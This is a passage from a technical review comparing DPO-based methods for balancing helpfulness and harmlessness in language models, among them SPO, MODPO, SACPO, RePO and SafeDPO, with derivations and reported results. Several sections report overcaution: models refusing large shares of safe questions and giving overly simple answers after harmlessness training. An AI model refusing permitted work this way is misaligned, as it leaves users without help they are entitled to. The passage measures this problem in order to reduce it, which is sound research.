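A margin is useful only if the scores used to compute it are reliable. MODPO can use separately labelled data such as HH-RLHF, but a harmlessness model trained on red-team conversations may not give useful margins for pairs of emails.

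### SPO takes its margin from the previous run

The margin doesn't need a separately trained scoring model if the developer has just finished a DPO run on the first objective. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, use the implicit reward from that run. Their method, SPO, begins with ordinary DPO, which turns the starting model π₀ into π₁. The second run then maximises r₂ under two constraints: the new policy must stay close to π₁, and its average r₁ must stay above a threshold. The solution is

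π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp((α · r₁(x,y) + r₂(x,y))/β)

where α sets how strongly the second run protects the first objective. Solving for r₂ and replacing r₁ with the implicit reward β · log(π₁/π₀) gives the loss

L = −E[log σ(β · D(π_θ, π₁) − α · β · D(π₁, π₀))]

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss with π₁ as the reference policy, and the second is the margin. Setting α = 0 removes the margin and leaves plain sequential DPO, so comparing the two isolates the margin's effect. The margin depends only on models that are already trained, so a developer can compute it once for each preference pair and store it.

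Lou and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the margin is small. Suppose the first run gave the rejected answer an implicit reward 3 points higher than the preferred one. The margin is then −0.3, and the pair's initial weight falls from 0.5β to 0.43β. In the MODPO example above, the same gap reduced the weight by more than 90%.

With more objectives, each new run adds a margin for every earlier run. If α is the same throughout, the margin for the most recent earlier run has a coefficient of α, the one before it α(1 − α), and so on. At α = 0.1, the first three coefficients are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081.

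### SPO against plain sequential DPO

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. For the main experiments, they added refusals to the data as completely harmless but unhelpful answers, to make the two objectives conflict more. They trained on helpfulness first and harmlessness second, with β = 0.1 and two passes through the data for each. They also trained the 7B model on the original data, with harmlessness first.

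The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers to those of plain sequential DPO. The first two tests measure helpfulness, and the last two measure harmlessness.

| Training data and model | Trained first | HH-RLHF helpful | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, 7B | Helpfulness | 81.5% | 78.0% | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| Altered, 13B | Helpfulness | 81.5% | 81.5% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
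| Original, 7B | Harmlessness | 53.1% | 56.3% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

In every row, SPO has its largest lead on the objective trained first, which the margin protects. On the altered data, this lead comes with lower harmlessness for the 7B model. The 13B model appears to gain on both objectives, but the scoring explains part of that. On the harmlessness tests, GPT-4's score averaged safety, understanding of the user's intent and quality of language. Lou and colleagues report that the 13B model trained with plain sequential DPO gave extremely simple, harmless answers, which can lose on understanding and language even when they are perfectly safe.

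SPO also beat Safe RLHF on all four tests at both sizes, by margins ranging from 51.3% on one harmlessness test to 82.8% on one helpfulness test. Against the 7B model trained only on helpfulness, SPO won almost half of the helpfulness comparisons and about 65% of the harmlessness ones.

To measure needless refusals, Lou and colleagues asked the 7B models 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval. They ran the harmlessness training on the altered data for five passes. Plain sequential DPO refused 62.5% of the questions after the first pass, 30.5% after the second and 46.0% after the fifth. SPO never refused. The difference is very large, but the training data was designed to provoke refusals.

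A second artificial test used four special tokens, one for each objective. In the pairs for an objective, the preferred answer always contained that objective's token, while the other three tokens appeared in answers only 10% of the time. An ideal model would include all four tokens in every answer.

| Share of answers with the token | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
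| SPO | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The failure of plain sequential DPO is surprising because these objectives don't conflict. An answer can contain all four tokens, and the labels for one token give no reason to drop another. In theory, the later runs should not have affected the first token. The result shows that real training can miss the theoretical optimum.

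On real data without added refusals, the difference was smaller. Lou and colleagues trained on four qualities from HelpSteer2 in sequence. SPO won 57.3% of comparisons with plain sequential DPO on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness and 57.6% on coherence. It won 49.4% on verbosity, the last quality in the sequence.

They also varied α from 0 to 0.7 in the harmlessness run of the 7B model. As α rose, the average helpfulness score rose and the harmlessness score fell, so α controls the trade-off between protecting the first objective and improving the second.

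### One target for all three methods

In theory, SACPO, MODPO and SPO all lead to the same kind of policy, although they look different. The comparison below comes from substituting the papers' formulas into one another and is not taken from any of them.

Start with SPO. The first run gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β). Put this into the formula for π₂, and the exponents add up:

π₂ ∝ π₀ · exp(((1 + α) · r₁ + r₂)/β)

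SPO therefore has the composite score (1 + α) · r₁ + r₂ as its target. MODPO's target is (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂ by construction, and SACPO's is r₁ + λ · r₂ by the theorem derived earlier. To compare them, divide each target and its KL penalty by the weight on r₁:

| Method | Target score | Weight of r₂ relative to r₁ | Rescaled β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | r₁ + λ · r₂ | λ | β |
| Plain sequential DPO | r₁ + r₂ | 1 | β |
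| MODPO | (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂ | w/(1 − w) | β/(1 − w) |
| SPO | (1 + α) · r₁ + r₂ | 1/(1 + α) | β/(1 + α) |

For example, MODPO with w = 0.5 and β = 0.05 has the same ideal policy as plain sequential DPO with β = 0.1.

The losses are also closer than they look. Suppose that MODPO's margin is the implicit reward of a DPO run with the same β, as in the BeaverTails experiment. Then r₁ equals β · log(π₁/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, and the expression inside σ becomes

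(β/w) · [D(π_θ, π₀) − (1 − w) · D(π₁, π₀)] = (β/w) · D(π_θ, π_mix), with π_mix ∝ π₀^w · π₁^(1−w)

The MODPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a geometric mixture of the starting model, π₀, and the first-run model, π₁, as the reference policy. The SPO loss can likewise be rewritten as DPO with the reference π₁ · (π₁/π₀)^α, rescaled to sum to one. MODPO's reference lies between π₀ and π₁, SACPO's is π₁ itself, and SPO's is slightly beyond π₁ in the direction the first run moved the model.

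SACPO and SPO continue training from the weights of π₁, whereas Zhou and colleagues start MODPO training from π₀. In MODPO, the new model therefore learns harmlessness only through the margins on the helpfulness pairs. If those pairs contain no attacks, much of what the harmlessness model learned about attacks may not carry over. With data like HH-RLHF, continuing from π₁ looks safer, although none of these experiments tests this.

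### Why such a small margin had a large effect

At α = 0.1, SPO's target gives the second objective a relative weight of 0.91 instead of 1. In the earlier three-answer example, with helpfulness as r₁, harmlessness as r₂ and β = 1, this lower weight raises the share of harmful detail from 15.3% to 16.9% and lowers refusals from 16.7% to 15.1%. More generally, the ideal policy makes each change in log odds from the first run a tenth larger. That alone seems too small an effect to reduce refusals on safe questions from 62.5% to zero.

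Lou and colleagues' win rates suggest a problem with the baseline, plain sequential DPO. On the altered data, SPO beat the 7B model trained only on harmlessness 64.6% of the time on the HH-RLHF helpfulness test, but beat plain sequential DPO 81.5% of the time. The same pattern appears on AlpacaEval and at 13B. So plain sequential DPO seems to have ended up less helpful than the harmlessness-only model, even though it began with a full helpfulness run. Forgetting can't explain this, because a model that forgot everything from that run should be about as helpful as the harmlessness-only model.

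A likelier explanation is that the second run went too far, since training on pairs that always prefer a refusal has no natural stopping point. The margin lowers the weight of those pairs from the start, and can lower it substantially when the first run has produced large score gaps. With an implicit reward gap of 14 in favour of the rejected answer, α = 0.1 gives a margin of −1.4 and cuts the initial weight from 0.5β to 0.2β. SPO may therefore work partly like a shorter or gentler second run, and if so, a larger KL coefficient might have much the same effect.

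The SACPO experiment supports this reading. It used the same order and the same β but the original data, and the harmlessness run lowered the helpfulness win rate by only about 6 points.

Over-training on refusals doesn't explain SPO's 77% win rate on harmlessness with the original data, where the model was trained for helpfulness second. In that order, plain sequential DPO lost almost no harmlessness in either Wachi and colleagues' SACPO experiment or Bhandari and colleagues' study. The three results aren't directly comparable, however, because Wachi and colleagues used a much smaller β for the harmlessness run, and Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed answers instead of generated text.

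### Tests by other groups

Several groups have since used MODPO or SPO as baselines for their own methods. These comparisons help rank the older methods against one another, but researchers may put less effort into tuning a baseline than into tuning their own method.

The most detailed test is in *OrthAlign*, by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, using either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2 for the last two. Each cell below gives, in per cent, the share of attacks answered harmlessly, the helpfulness win rate and a truthfulness score.

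| Model and data | DPO | MODPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 / 70.9 / 67.0 | 56.5 / 71.4 / 65.8 | 58.4 / 71.1 / 64.2 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 / 72.9 / 66.5 | 71.0 / 69.4 / 62.1 | 66.2 / 68.2 / 62.0 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 / 72.9 / 66.6 | 58.1 / 73.4 / 60.0 | 68.1 / 75.5 / 61.6 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 71.4 / 61.6 / 59.3 | 84.0 / 65.2 / 56.3 |

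Both margins preserved more harmlessness than DPO in all four settings, by 4 to 45 points. Both also lowered truthfulness, the last objective, by 1 to 10 points. The shared target predicts a drop, since a margin gives the earlier objectives more weight.

With only two objectives, the advantage disappeared. On Llama 3, DPO reached 71.24% harmlessness and 60.24% helpfulness, and SPO reached 71.15% and 61.24%. One would expect results this close from a small α. MODPO did better on helpfulness, at 67.95%, but its harmlessness of 48.46% was barely above the starting model's 46.73%. Yet with the same model and HelpSteer2, MODPO kept 71.0% harmlessness after three objectives. Such a large difference suggests that the baselines are sensitive to their settings.

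*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reuses the sequential baseline figures from OrthAlign, with which it shares several authors, and adds a separate test on mixed harmlessness and helpfulness data. In that test, ordinary DPO scored 56.15% on harmlessness and 71.05% on helpfulness, while MODPO scored 69.42% and 75.03%. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that MODPO beats training on both sets at once. But two other baselines were much safer than MODPO, with about 95% harmlessness and helpfulness near 70%.

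*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares MODPO with PPO trained on an equally weighted sum of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness scores. MODPO improved all three scores over the base model. PPO reached the highest helpfulness, 0.676 against MODPO's 0.618, but lowered honesty and truthfulness below the base model's scores. This supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that MODPO can compete with reinforcement learning, although which method is better depends on how much each objective matters.

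*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a less favourable result in a test of three objectives for a helpful assistant. MODPO had normalised scores of 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08, while ordinary DPO scored 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11 after training only on pairs in which the separate reward models preferred the same answer. On this task, leaving out the conflicting pairs worked better than reducing their weight with a margin.

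## Setting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness

SACPO, MODPO and SPO each require the developer to choose how much weight harmlessness gets relative to helpfulness. In SACPO, this is the safety weight λ. Its right value, λ*, is the one at which the model's average harmlessness just reaches the threshold b. Safe RLHF searches for λ* during training, but with DPO the developer has to find it some other way.

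### Why the loss doesn't reveal the right λ

Finding out whether λ is too low requires measuring the harmlessness of the trained model's answers. The DPO loss can't replace this measurement, because it includes neither those answers nor a score for them. In theory, the lowest achievable loss is also the same for every λ, because training stops when the log ratios, multiplied by β/λ, match the score gaps in the data.

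The developer therefore has to pick a value, complete the second run, sample answers, score them with a judge or classifier, and repeat this with another value. This takes many test prompts as well as computing time. If each comparison is an independent win or loss, separating a win rate of 70% from one of 75% by two standard errors takes more than 600 prompts per model.

Constrained DPO trains a policy for the current λ, measures the policy's safety, then changes λ and trains again. Wachi and colleagues decided against adjusting λ during training. They argue that evaluations of a language model are too noisy and inconsistent to guide the adjustments, and that repeated optimisation makes learning slow and unstable.

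### What λ means in Bradley-Terry units

If both scores come from Bradley-Terry models, they have a common unit. A gap of one point means that 73% of annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer. With λ = 1, a 73% majority for one answer on harmlessness exactly offsets a 73% majority for the other on helpfulness. With a larger λ, the same harmlessness majority offsets a larger helpfulness majority:

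| λ | Second-run coefficient if β = 0.1 | Helpfulness majority that a 73% harmlessness majority offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.995% |

These are the four values that Wachi and colleagues tried with helpfulness first. Seen this way, λ = 10 is extreme.

The common unit, though, measures how much annotators agree, not how much harm an answer does. If everyone agrees that an insult is worse than a polite reply and that a bomb recipe is worse than a refusal, the two gaps can be equally large. Careless labelling also shrinks the estimated gaps. Suppose a harmlessness gap is 2, so that 88% of careful annotators prefer the safer answer. If annotators guess on a fifth of the pairs, the rate drops to 80% and the estimated gap to 1.4. The developer would then need λ = 1.4 to give harmlessness the influence intended at λ = 1. A value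 of λ that worked on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

### Sweeping over β/λ

The right λ is hard to know in advance, so the obvious approach is to train models with several values and choose among them. In theory, each model lies on the Pareto front. The ideal policy for a given λ maximises R + λ · G, where R is again the helpfulness objective with its KL penalty and G is the average harmlessness, so no policy can improve on it in R or G without doing worse in the other.

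Raising λ also never lowers G in theory. Let policy 1 be optimal for λ₁ and policy 2 for a larger λ₂. Then

R₁ + λ₁ · G₁ ≥ R₂ + λ₁ · G₂

R₂ + λ₂ · G₂ ≥ R₁ + λ₂ · G₁

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁) · (G₂ − G₁) ≥ 0, so G₂ is at least as large as G₁. If every possible policy were available, a sweep could reach the whole front, because G is linear in the policy and R is concave. A real network can represent only some policies, and training may not find the best of them, so the sweep only approximates the front.

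Raising λ in SACPO's DPO-DPO sequence brought diminishing returns. Going from λ = 1 to 2 raised the harmlessness win rate by 12.5 points and lowered the helpfulness win rate by 0.9. Going from 2 to 4 raised harmlessness by another 10.8 points and lowered helpfulness by 3.7. From 4 to 10, helpfulness fell by another 5.8 points and harmlessness didn't improve. The λ = 4 model has higher win rates on both tests than the λ = 10 model, so the λ = 10 model isn't on the Pareto front, although Wachi and colleagues describe the result as close to one. The useful values here were between 1 and 4, and a coarse sweep that doubles λ each time would have found them.

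Published fronts can look tidier than the results a developer will get. For MODPO, Zhou and colleagues tested each model after every tenth of a pass through the data, and for clarity they plotted only the results that were on a front. They also list the weighted sum as a limitation, because people's real preferences may not combine that way.

### Averaging a cautious model with a helpful one

Wachi and colleagues' cheaper alternative to a sweep, P-SACPO, trains only one model in the second run, with a λ that is deliberately too large. They used the λ = 10 model. They then averaged its parameters with those of the helpfulness-trained model:

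θ_merged = q · θ_cautious + (1 − q) · θ_helpful

The method assumes that λ* lies between 0 and the large value, here written λ̄. The experiments used q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Trying another q requires no training, but someone still has to judge each merged model's answers.

Wachi and colleagues justify the averaging by earlier findings that it works for models fine-tuned from the same starting point. The closed-form solution suggests a more specific reason. Suppose that averaging the parameters also averages the log probabilities of answers, apart from a constant for each prompt. Then

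π_merged ∝ π_r^(1−q) · π_cautious^q ∝ π_r · exp(q · λ̄ · g/β)

This is the ideal policy for λ = q · λ̄, so the three merged models would correspond to λ = 2.5, 5 and 7.5. In the three-answer example, merging the helpfulness-trained policy with the λ = 2 policy at q = 0.5 gives the same probabilities as λ = 1: 15% for harmful detail, 68% for safe partial help and 17% for refusal. Choosing between the two models at random for each answer would be much worse, giving harmful detail 40% of the time. In a real network, log probabilities don't change linearly with the parameters, so the match is only approximate.

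### Merging models trained separately

A developer could also train two models from the same starting model, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and average them. Three groups tried this, and each found that its own method did better, at least on helpfulness.

Wachi and colleagues report that P-SACPO outperformed such an average. In tests with synthetic feedback, Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO consistently beat this approach, which they call "DPO soups", at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. Lou and colleagues merged two DPO models trained on their altered data, which contained added refusals. SPO won 79.0% of comparisons with the merged model on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, but 41.2% on the harmlessness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They conclude that the harmless model dominated the merged one, possibly because refusals follow simpler patterns than helpful answers.

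The assumption about log probabilities shows one way in which the two kinds of merging differ. In P-SACPO, the cautious model descends from the helpful one, so both contain the whole helpfulness run. Averaging them reduces only the harmlessness part. Separately trained models have nothing in common except the starting model, so averaging weakens both parts:

| Merged models | Helpfulness score keeps | Harmlessness score keeps |
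|---|---|---|
| Helpful model and its cautious descendant | 1 | q |
| Separately trained models | 1 − q | q |

In the three-answer example, averaging separately trained policies at q = 0.5 leaves harmful detail at 30%, twice its share under joint training with λ = 1. Changing q alters the ratio between the two scores but can't restore both to full weight.

This dilution doesn't explain the MODPO result, because MODPO's weights add up to one, so its target is diluted too. Under the same assumption, the average of two DPO models has exactly the ideal policy that MODPO aims for, so the difference must come from imperfect training or from the averaging itself. Averaging is probably less accurate for separately trained models than for a parent and its descendant, which differ only by the changes made in the second run. Two separate runs may have changed the same parameters in incompatible ways,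 and neither run tested the midpoint.

Dilution also doesn't explain why harmlessness dominated in Lou and colleagues' test. The altered data may matter more than the merging. Against the 7B model trained with plain sequential DPO on the same data, SPO won 78.0% of comparisons on helpfulness and 40.5% on harmlessness, almost the same as against the merged model. Both ways of combining the objectives favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. This would be expected if harmlessness pairs with obvious winners produce much larger implicit rewards, because a very large reward can outweigh a small one even when both are halved.

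Lou and colleagues also merged two reward models, which predict preferences without writing any text. The helpfulness model predicted 67.1% of the helpfulness labels and 37.1% of the harmlessness labels correctly, while the harmlessness model predicted 35.4% and 71.0%. The merged model, an average of the two, scored 51.2% and 48.2%, about the same as guessing. Each original model was worse than chance on the other's labels, so averaging them largely cancelled out what they had learned.

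In a test with less conflict between objectives, SPO beat a merge of four DPO models trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. It won on all four, with win rates from 53.3% to 73.5%, and by wider margins than it beat plain sequential DPO. Dilution fits this result well, because an equal average of four models keeps only a quarter of each score.

### Computing λ before training

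Merging and sweeping both find λ by trial and error. In their work on optimal dualization, Huang and colleagues compute λ first, then train the final model once. Let h(x,y) be an answer's harmlessness score minus the reference policy's average and minus b, the margin by which the new policy must beat that average. The constraint is that the average of h must be at least zero.

For any λ, the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian has a closed form:

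D(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y[exp((r(x,y) + λ · h(x,y))/β)]]

The inner average is over answers from the *reference* policy, so a developer can sample answers once, score them and reuse the scores for every λ, b and β. D is convex, and its slope at λ is the average of h under the ideal policy for that λ. If the slope is negative, the policy would miss the requirement and λ should rise. λ* is the value of λ ≥ 0 that minimises D, and a developer can find it by searching over one variable, without training the language model.

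In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0 is a margin of 0.5 over the reference policy's average of −0.5, so h equals g. The slope rises from −1.35 at λ = 0 to 0.54 at λ = 1 and crosses zero at λ = 0.66, as in the earlier table.

The first version of the method, MoCAN, needs a reward model and a safety model. Once λ* is computed, MoCAN labels pairs of answers by choosing each winner at random, with the Bradley-Terry probability given by the composite score r + λ* · g, and runs DPO on these labels. Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as SACPO, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and computed λ for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4.

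The predicted safety gains closely matched those of the trained models, and the models nearly met the constraints. At λ = 0.75, both helpfulness and harmlessness scores improved over the starting model. Because the same cost model predicted and measured the gains, the test shows that the calculation works but not that the scores reflect actual harm.

A small β could make the calculation less reliable. With β = 0.1, a composite score one point higher gives an answer e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times the weight in the average. One or two of the 128 answers may then determine the result for a prompt, and the calculation can't account for safer answers missing from the sample.

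The other version, PECAN, doesn't use reward models. It trains one DPO model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and uses their implicit rewards as scores. These scores give only differences between answers, which is enough to measure a margin over the reference policy. A third DPO run then trains the final model. The β of both earlier models must be known, so many downloaded models can't be used. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the PECAN models' answers with the starting model's, but they didn't check whether the models met their constraints, because PECAN has no safety model for doing so.

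SACPO could use the same λ*, with β/λ* as the coefficient for its second run, because the ideal policy is the same. The developer would first have to train a separate harmlessness model, in addition to the two usual runs. Training that model takes about as much compute as adding one more point to a sweep.

### Weights that vary during training or use

Some developers would prefer one model whose balance they can change for each user. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* that their method, λ-DPO, allows this without retraining. Here λ is a list of weights that add up to one, not the safety weight.

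Each prompt has several candidate answers, and for each objective k the data give a target distribution p_k over them. Training draws a set of weights w_k and pushes the model's preferences among the candidates towards the mixture Σ w_k · p_k. The weights can come from a uniform distribution or from a scheduler that favours weights that have produced better benchmark results so far.

It is unclear from the published loss how a user could adjust the balance after training. The policy receives the prompt but not the weights. Because the loss is linear in the weights, its average over many random draws equals the loss for the average weights, so training would produce a single compromise. To respond to a new setting, the model would need the weights as an input, for example in the prompt.

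Mixing distributions also differs from adding scores. If the targets in the three-answer example are proportional to exp(r) and exp(g), an equal mixture assigns 34% probability to harmful detail, whereas averaging the scores assigns it 19%. In a mixture, an answer that is very good on one objective keeps a large share even if it is terrible on the other, which is a drawback when the other objective is harmlessness.

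Sun and colleagues report that their method has higher average accuracy than DPO on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, for example 63.26% against 58.44% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. None of the six measures harmlessness. The benchmarks also can't show whether the weights control behaviour, because average accuracy was almost the same with all the weight on helpfulness (45.63%) as with all of it on honesty (45.61%). If a scheduler used such benchmarks to set the weights, the scores would not indicate which weights make the model safer.

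### Safe on average, with unsafe answers

Even a perfectly chosen λ only guarantees that a model meets the safety limit on average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem *safety compensation*. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Making the safe answer even safer would allow a worse answer elsewhere while still meeting the limit.

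Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In the example, the average is now 2.5, and only improving the unsafe answer can lower it. The policy maximises

E[r(x,y) − λ · max(C(x,y), 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

RePO is a reinforcement learning method with a reward model and a cost model. It trains on reward alone where the current answer is safe, and on reward and cost together where it is unsafe. λ rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, up to a maximum, and never falls. It is no longer a Lagrange multiplier with an ideal value, because the Slater condition fails. That condition requires some policy to keep the new average strictly below the limit of zero, and no policy can.

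In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model with an average cost already below zero but nearly half of its answers unsafe. Training with the average constraint brought no further improvement in safety, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
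|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

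On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and SACPO both have average costs far below zero, yet the cost model rates 9% and 19% of their answers unsafe, respectively. Peng and colleagues warn about this pattern. SACPO's result on Llama has a different cause, since its average cost of 4.12 exceeds even the ordinary limit. Its second run gave harmlessness too little influence, which the DPO loss would not have revealed.

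RePO produces the highest proportion of safe answers on both language models, whether the judge is the cost model or GPT-4. The cost model's scores are weaker evidence, because RePO and Safe RLHF were trained against it. On Alpaca, GPT-4's ratings put Safe RLHF and SACPO in the opposite order from the cost model's, and even with RePO they class 28% of answers as unsafe. How well a limit on every answer works depends on how accurately the cost model estimates where harm begins.

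DPO can't apply this remedy with comparisons alone. However, a developer could use the safe and unsafe labels in datasets such as BeaverTails to drop harmlessness pairs in which both answers are safe. Under RePO's rule, such answers are equally good. Dropping these pairs would also remove one reason the model might refuse instead of giving a safe, helpful answer.

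## Handling both objectives in a single run

The simplest alternative to stepwise alignment is to put the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs into one dataset and run DPO once. A developer can also keep the datasets apart and minimise a weighted sum of their losses,

L = (1 − w) · L_help + w · L_harmless

where w is the weight on harmlessness. Mixing the data is a form of weighting too, because a dataset with twice as many pairs counts for twice as much in the average.

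### One pair with opposite labels

Suppose a user asks a dangerous question, and the pair consists of a detailed answer and a refusal. Every annotator finds the detailed answer more helpful and the refusal more harmless. Let D be the detailed answer's log ratio to the reference policy minus the refusal's. The helpfulness loss for this pair is −log σ(β · D), and the harmlessness loss is −log σ(−β · D).

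At the start of training D is zero, and before weighting the two losses push it in opposite directions with equal force, β/2. They cancel when w = 0.5. When w = 0.8, a net push of 0.3β towards the refusal remains, which fades as D falls until training settles at β · D = −1.39. A pair with opposite labels still affects training when w = 0.5. Its loss is lowest at D = 0, so it pulls the policy towards the reference's preference between the two answers, and any improvement has to come from other pairs.

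Weighted losses also have a different target from multi-objective RLHF. If annotators disagree among themselves, the loss is lowest when

σ(β · D) = (1 − w) · p_help + w · p_harmless

where p_help and p_harmless are the shares of annotators who prefer the detailed answer on each criterion. The weights therefore average preference *rates*, while multi-objective RLHF and MODPO average *scores*. Say 88% of annotators find the detailed answer more helpful, a score gap of 2, and 99.75% find the refusal more harmless, a gap of 6. With w = 0.5, averaging the scores gives β · D = −2. Averaging the rates gives 44%, or β · D = −0.23. A more dangerous answer would hardly change the second figure, because p_harmless is already close to zero. This may be one reason why MODPO did better than loss weighting in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

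In a collection like HH-RLHF, where the two datasets share almost no prompts, no pair gets opposite labels. An unrestricted policy could then minimise both losses completely, and the weight w wouldn't matter. The weight matters in practice because the same parameters produce all the answers and training stops early. The model learns to be helpful on one kind of prompt and harmless on another, but no pair trains it to be both at once.

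### Changing the labels

If the two labels disagree, the developer can replace them with a single label before training with DPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* labels the answer with the higher score r − λ · C as preferred, where r is the reward and C the cost. Suppose the detailed answer has a reward 2 points higher than the refusal's and a cost 3 points higher. The detailed answer then scores half a point higher at λ = 0.5 and one point lower at λ = 1, so the label changes at λ = 2/3. The method, constrained DPO (C-DPO), adjusts λ between runs and relabels the pairs each time. Each run handles both objectives, but the procedure needs several runs, a reward model and a cost model.

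*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO, 2024) combines the helpfulness and safety labels into one ranking of the answers, which then guides a single supervised run. Any such ranking has to fix in advance which answer ranks higher when the labels conflict. If safety always comes first, the ranking needs no λ, but even a very helpful answer then ranks below a safe one if it is slightly risky.

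### SafeDPO

Safe RLHF and SACPO limit the average harm. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the stricter requirement that the policy must never give an unsafe answer, so that C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer with any probability. They build this requirement into the score:

r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) if C(x,y) ≤ 0, and −∞ otherwise

The closed form from the DPO derivation still applies, now with the factor exp(r_c(x,y)/β). Since exp(−∞) is zero, unsafe answers get zero probability. Safe answers keep the relative probabilities that helpfulness training alone would give them. For this argument, Kim and colleagues assume that on every prompt the reference policy gives safe answers at least some fixed total probability. They consider this assumption mild because a refusal is always available.

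In the three-answer example from earlier, the SafeDPO optimum assigns 0% probability to harmful detail, 80% to safe partial help and 20% to refusal. SACPO approaches the same policy as λ grows, but only because partial help and refusal have the same harmlessness score in this example. If refusal had a slightly higher harmlessness score, a very large λ would shift SACPO's policy towards refusal. The SafeDPO optimum would still favour partial help, since SafeDPO treats all safe answers as equally safe.

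Nobody can observe r_c directly, but the safe and unsafe marks in PKU-SafeRLHF are enough to decide most comparisons. SafeDPO processes each helpfulness pair by three rules:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

Write h = 1 for an unsafe answer and h = 0 for a safe one. With y_w and y_l as the preferred and rejected answers after any swap, and D(π_θ, π_ref) as in the MODPO loss, the SafeDPO loss is

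L = −E[log σ(β · D(π_θ, π_ref) − (h_l − h_w) · Δ)]

The method adds one hyperparameter, a margin Δ ≥ 0 that applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. At Δ = 0, such a pair starts with the usual weight of β/2. At Δ = 10, it starts with almost the full β, and the weight falls to β/2 only when the implicit reward gap reaches 10.

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the set of optimal policies. Under r_c, a safe answer should beat an unsafe one with certainty, so the ideal gap between them is infinite, and subtracting a finite margin makes no difference. Because the labels are again unanimous, the KL penalty sets no finite limit on this gap. Where a real model ends up therefore still depends on Δ and on how long it trains.

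### SafeDPO in tests

The main experiment used the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as the SACPO study. The model was fine-tuned on answers from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and then trained with SafeDPO. A cost model rated about 97% of its answers to test prompts harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Results were similar for every Δ from 0 to 20, but Δ = 50 reduced helpfulness. With five starting models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers harmless.

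Swapping pairs proved essential. When Kim and colleagues instead removed every pair whose more helpful answer was unsafe and ran ordinary DPO on helpfulness, the resulting model was far less safe. Adding the margin to ordinary DPO didn't close the gap either. The model apparently has to see examples where an unsafe answer loses even though it is more helpful.

Human judges were less positive about helpfulness than the automatic ones. Five annotators rated two answers per model to each of 100 test questions:

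| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The reward model and GPT-4 both rated SafeDPO more helpful than the starting model, but people gave it a score more than 40% lower. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the dataset and their annotator instructions defining helpfulness differently. Part of the drop is intended, since many of the questions are dangerous. The table also shows that SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF without any scoring models or reinforcement learning.

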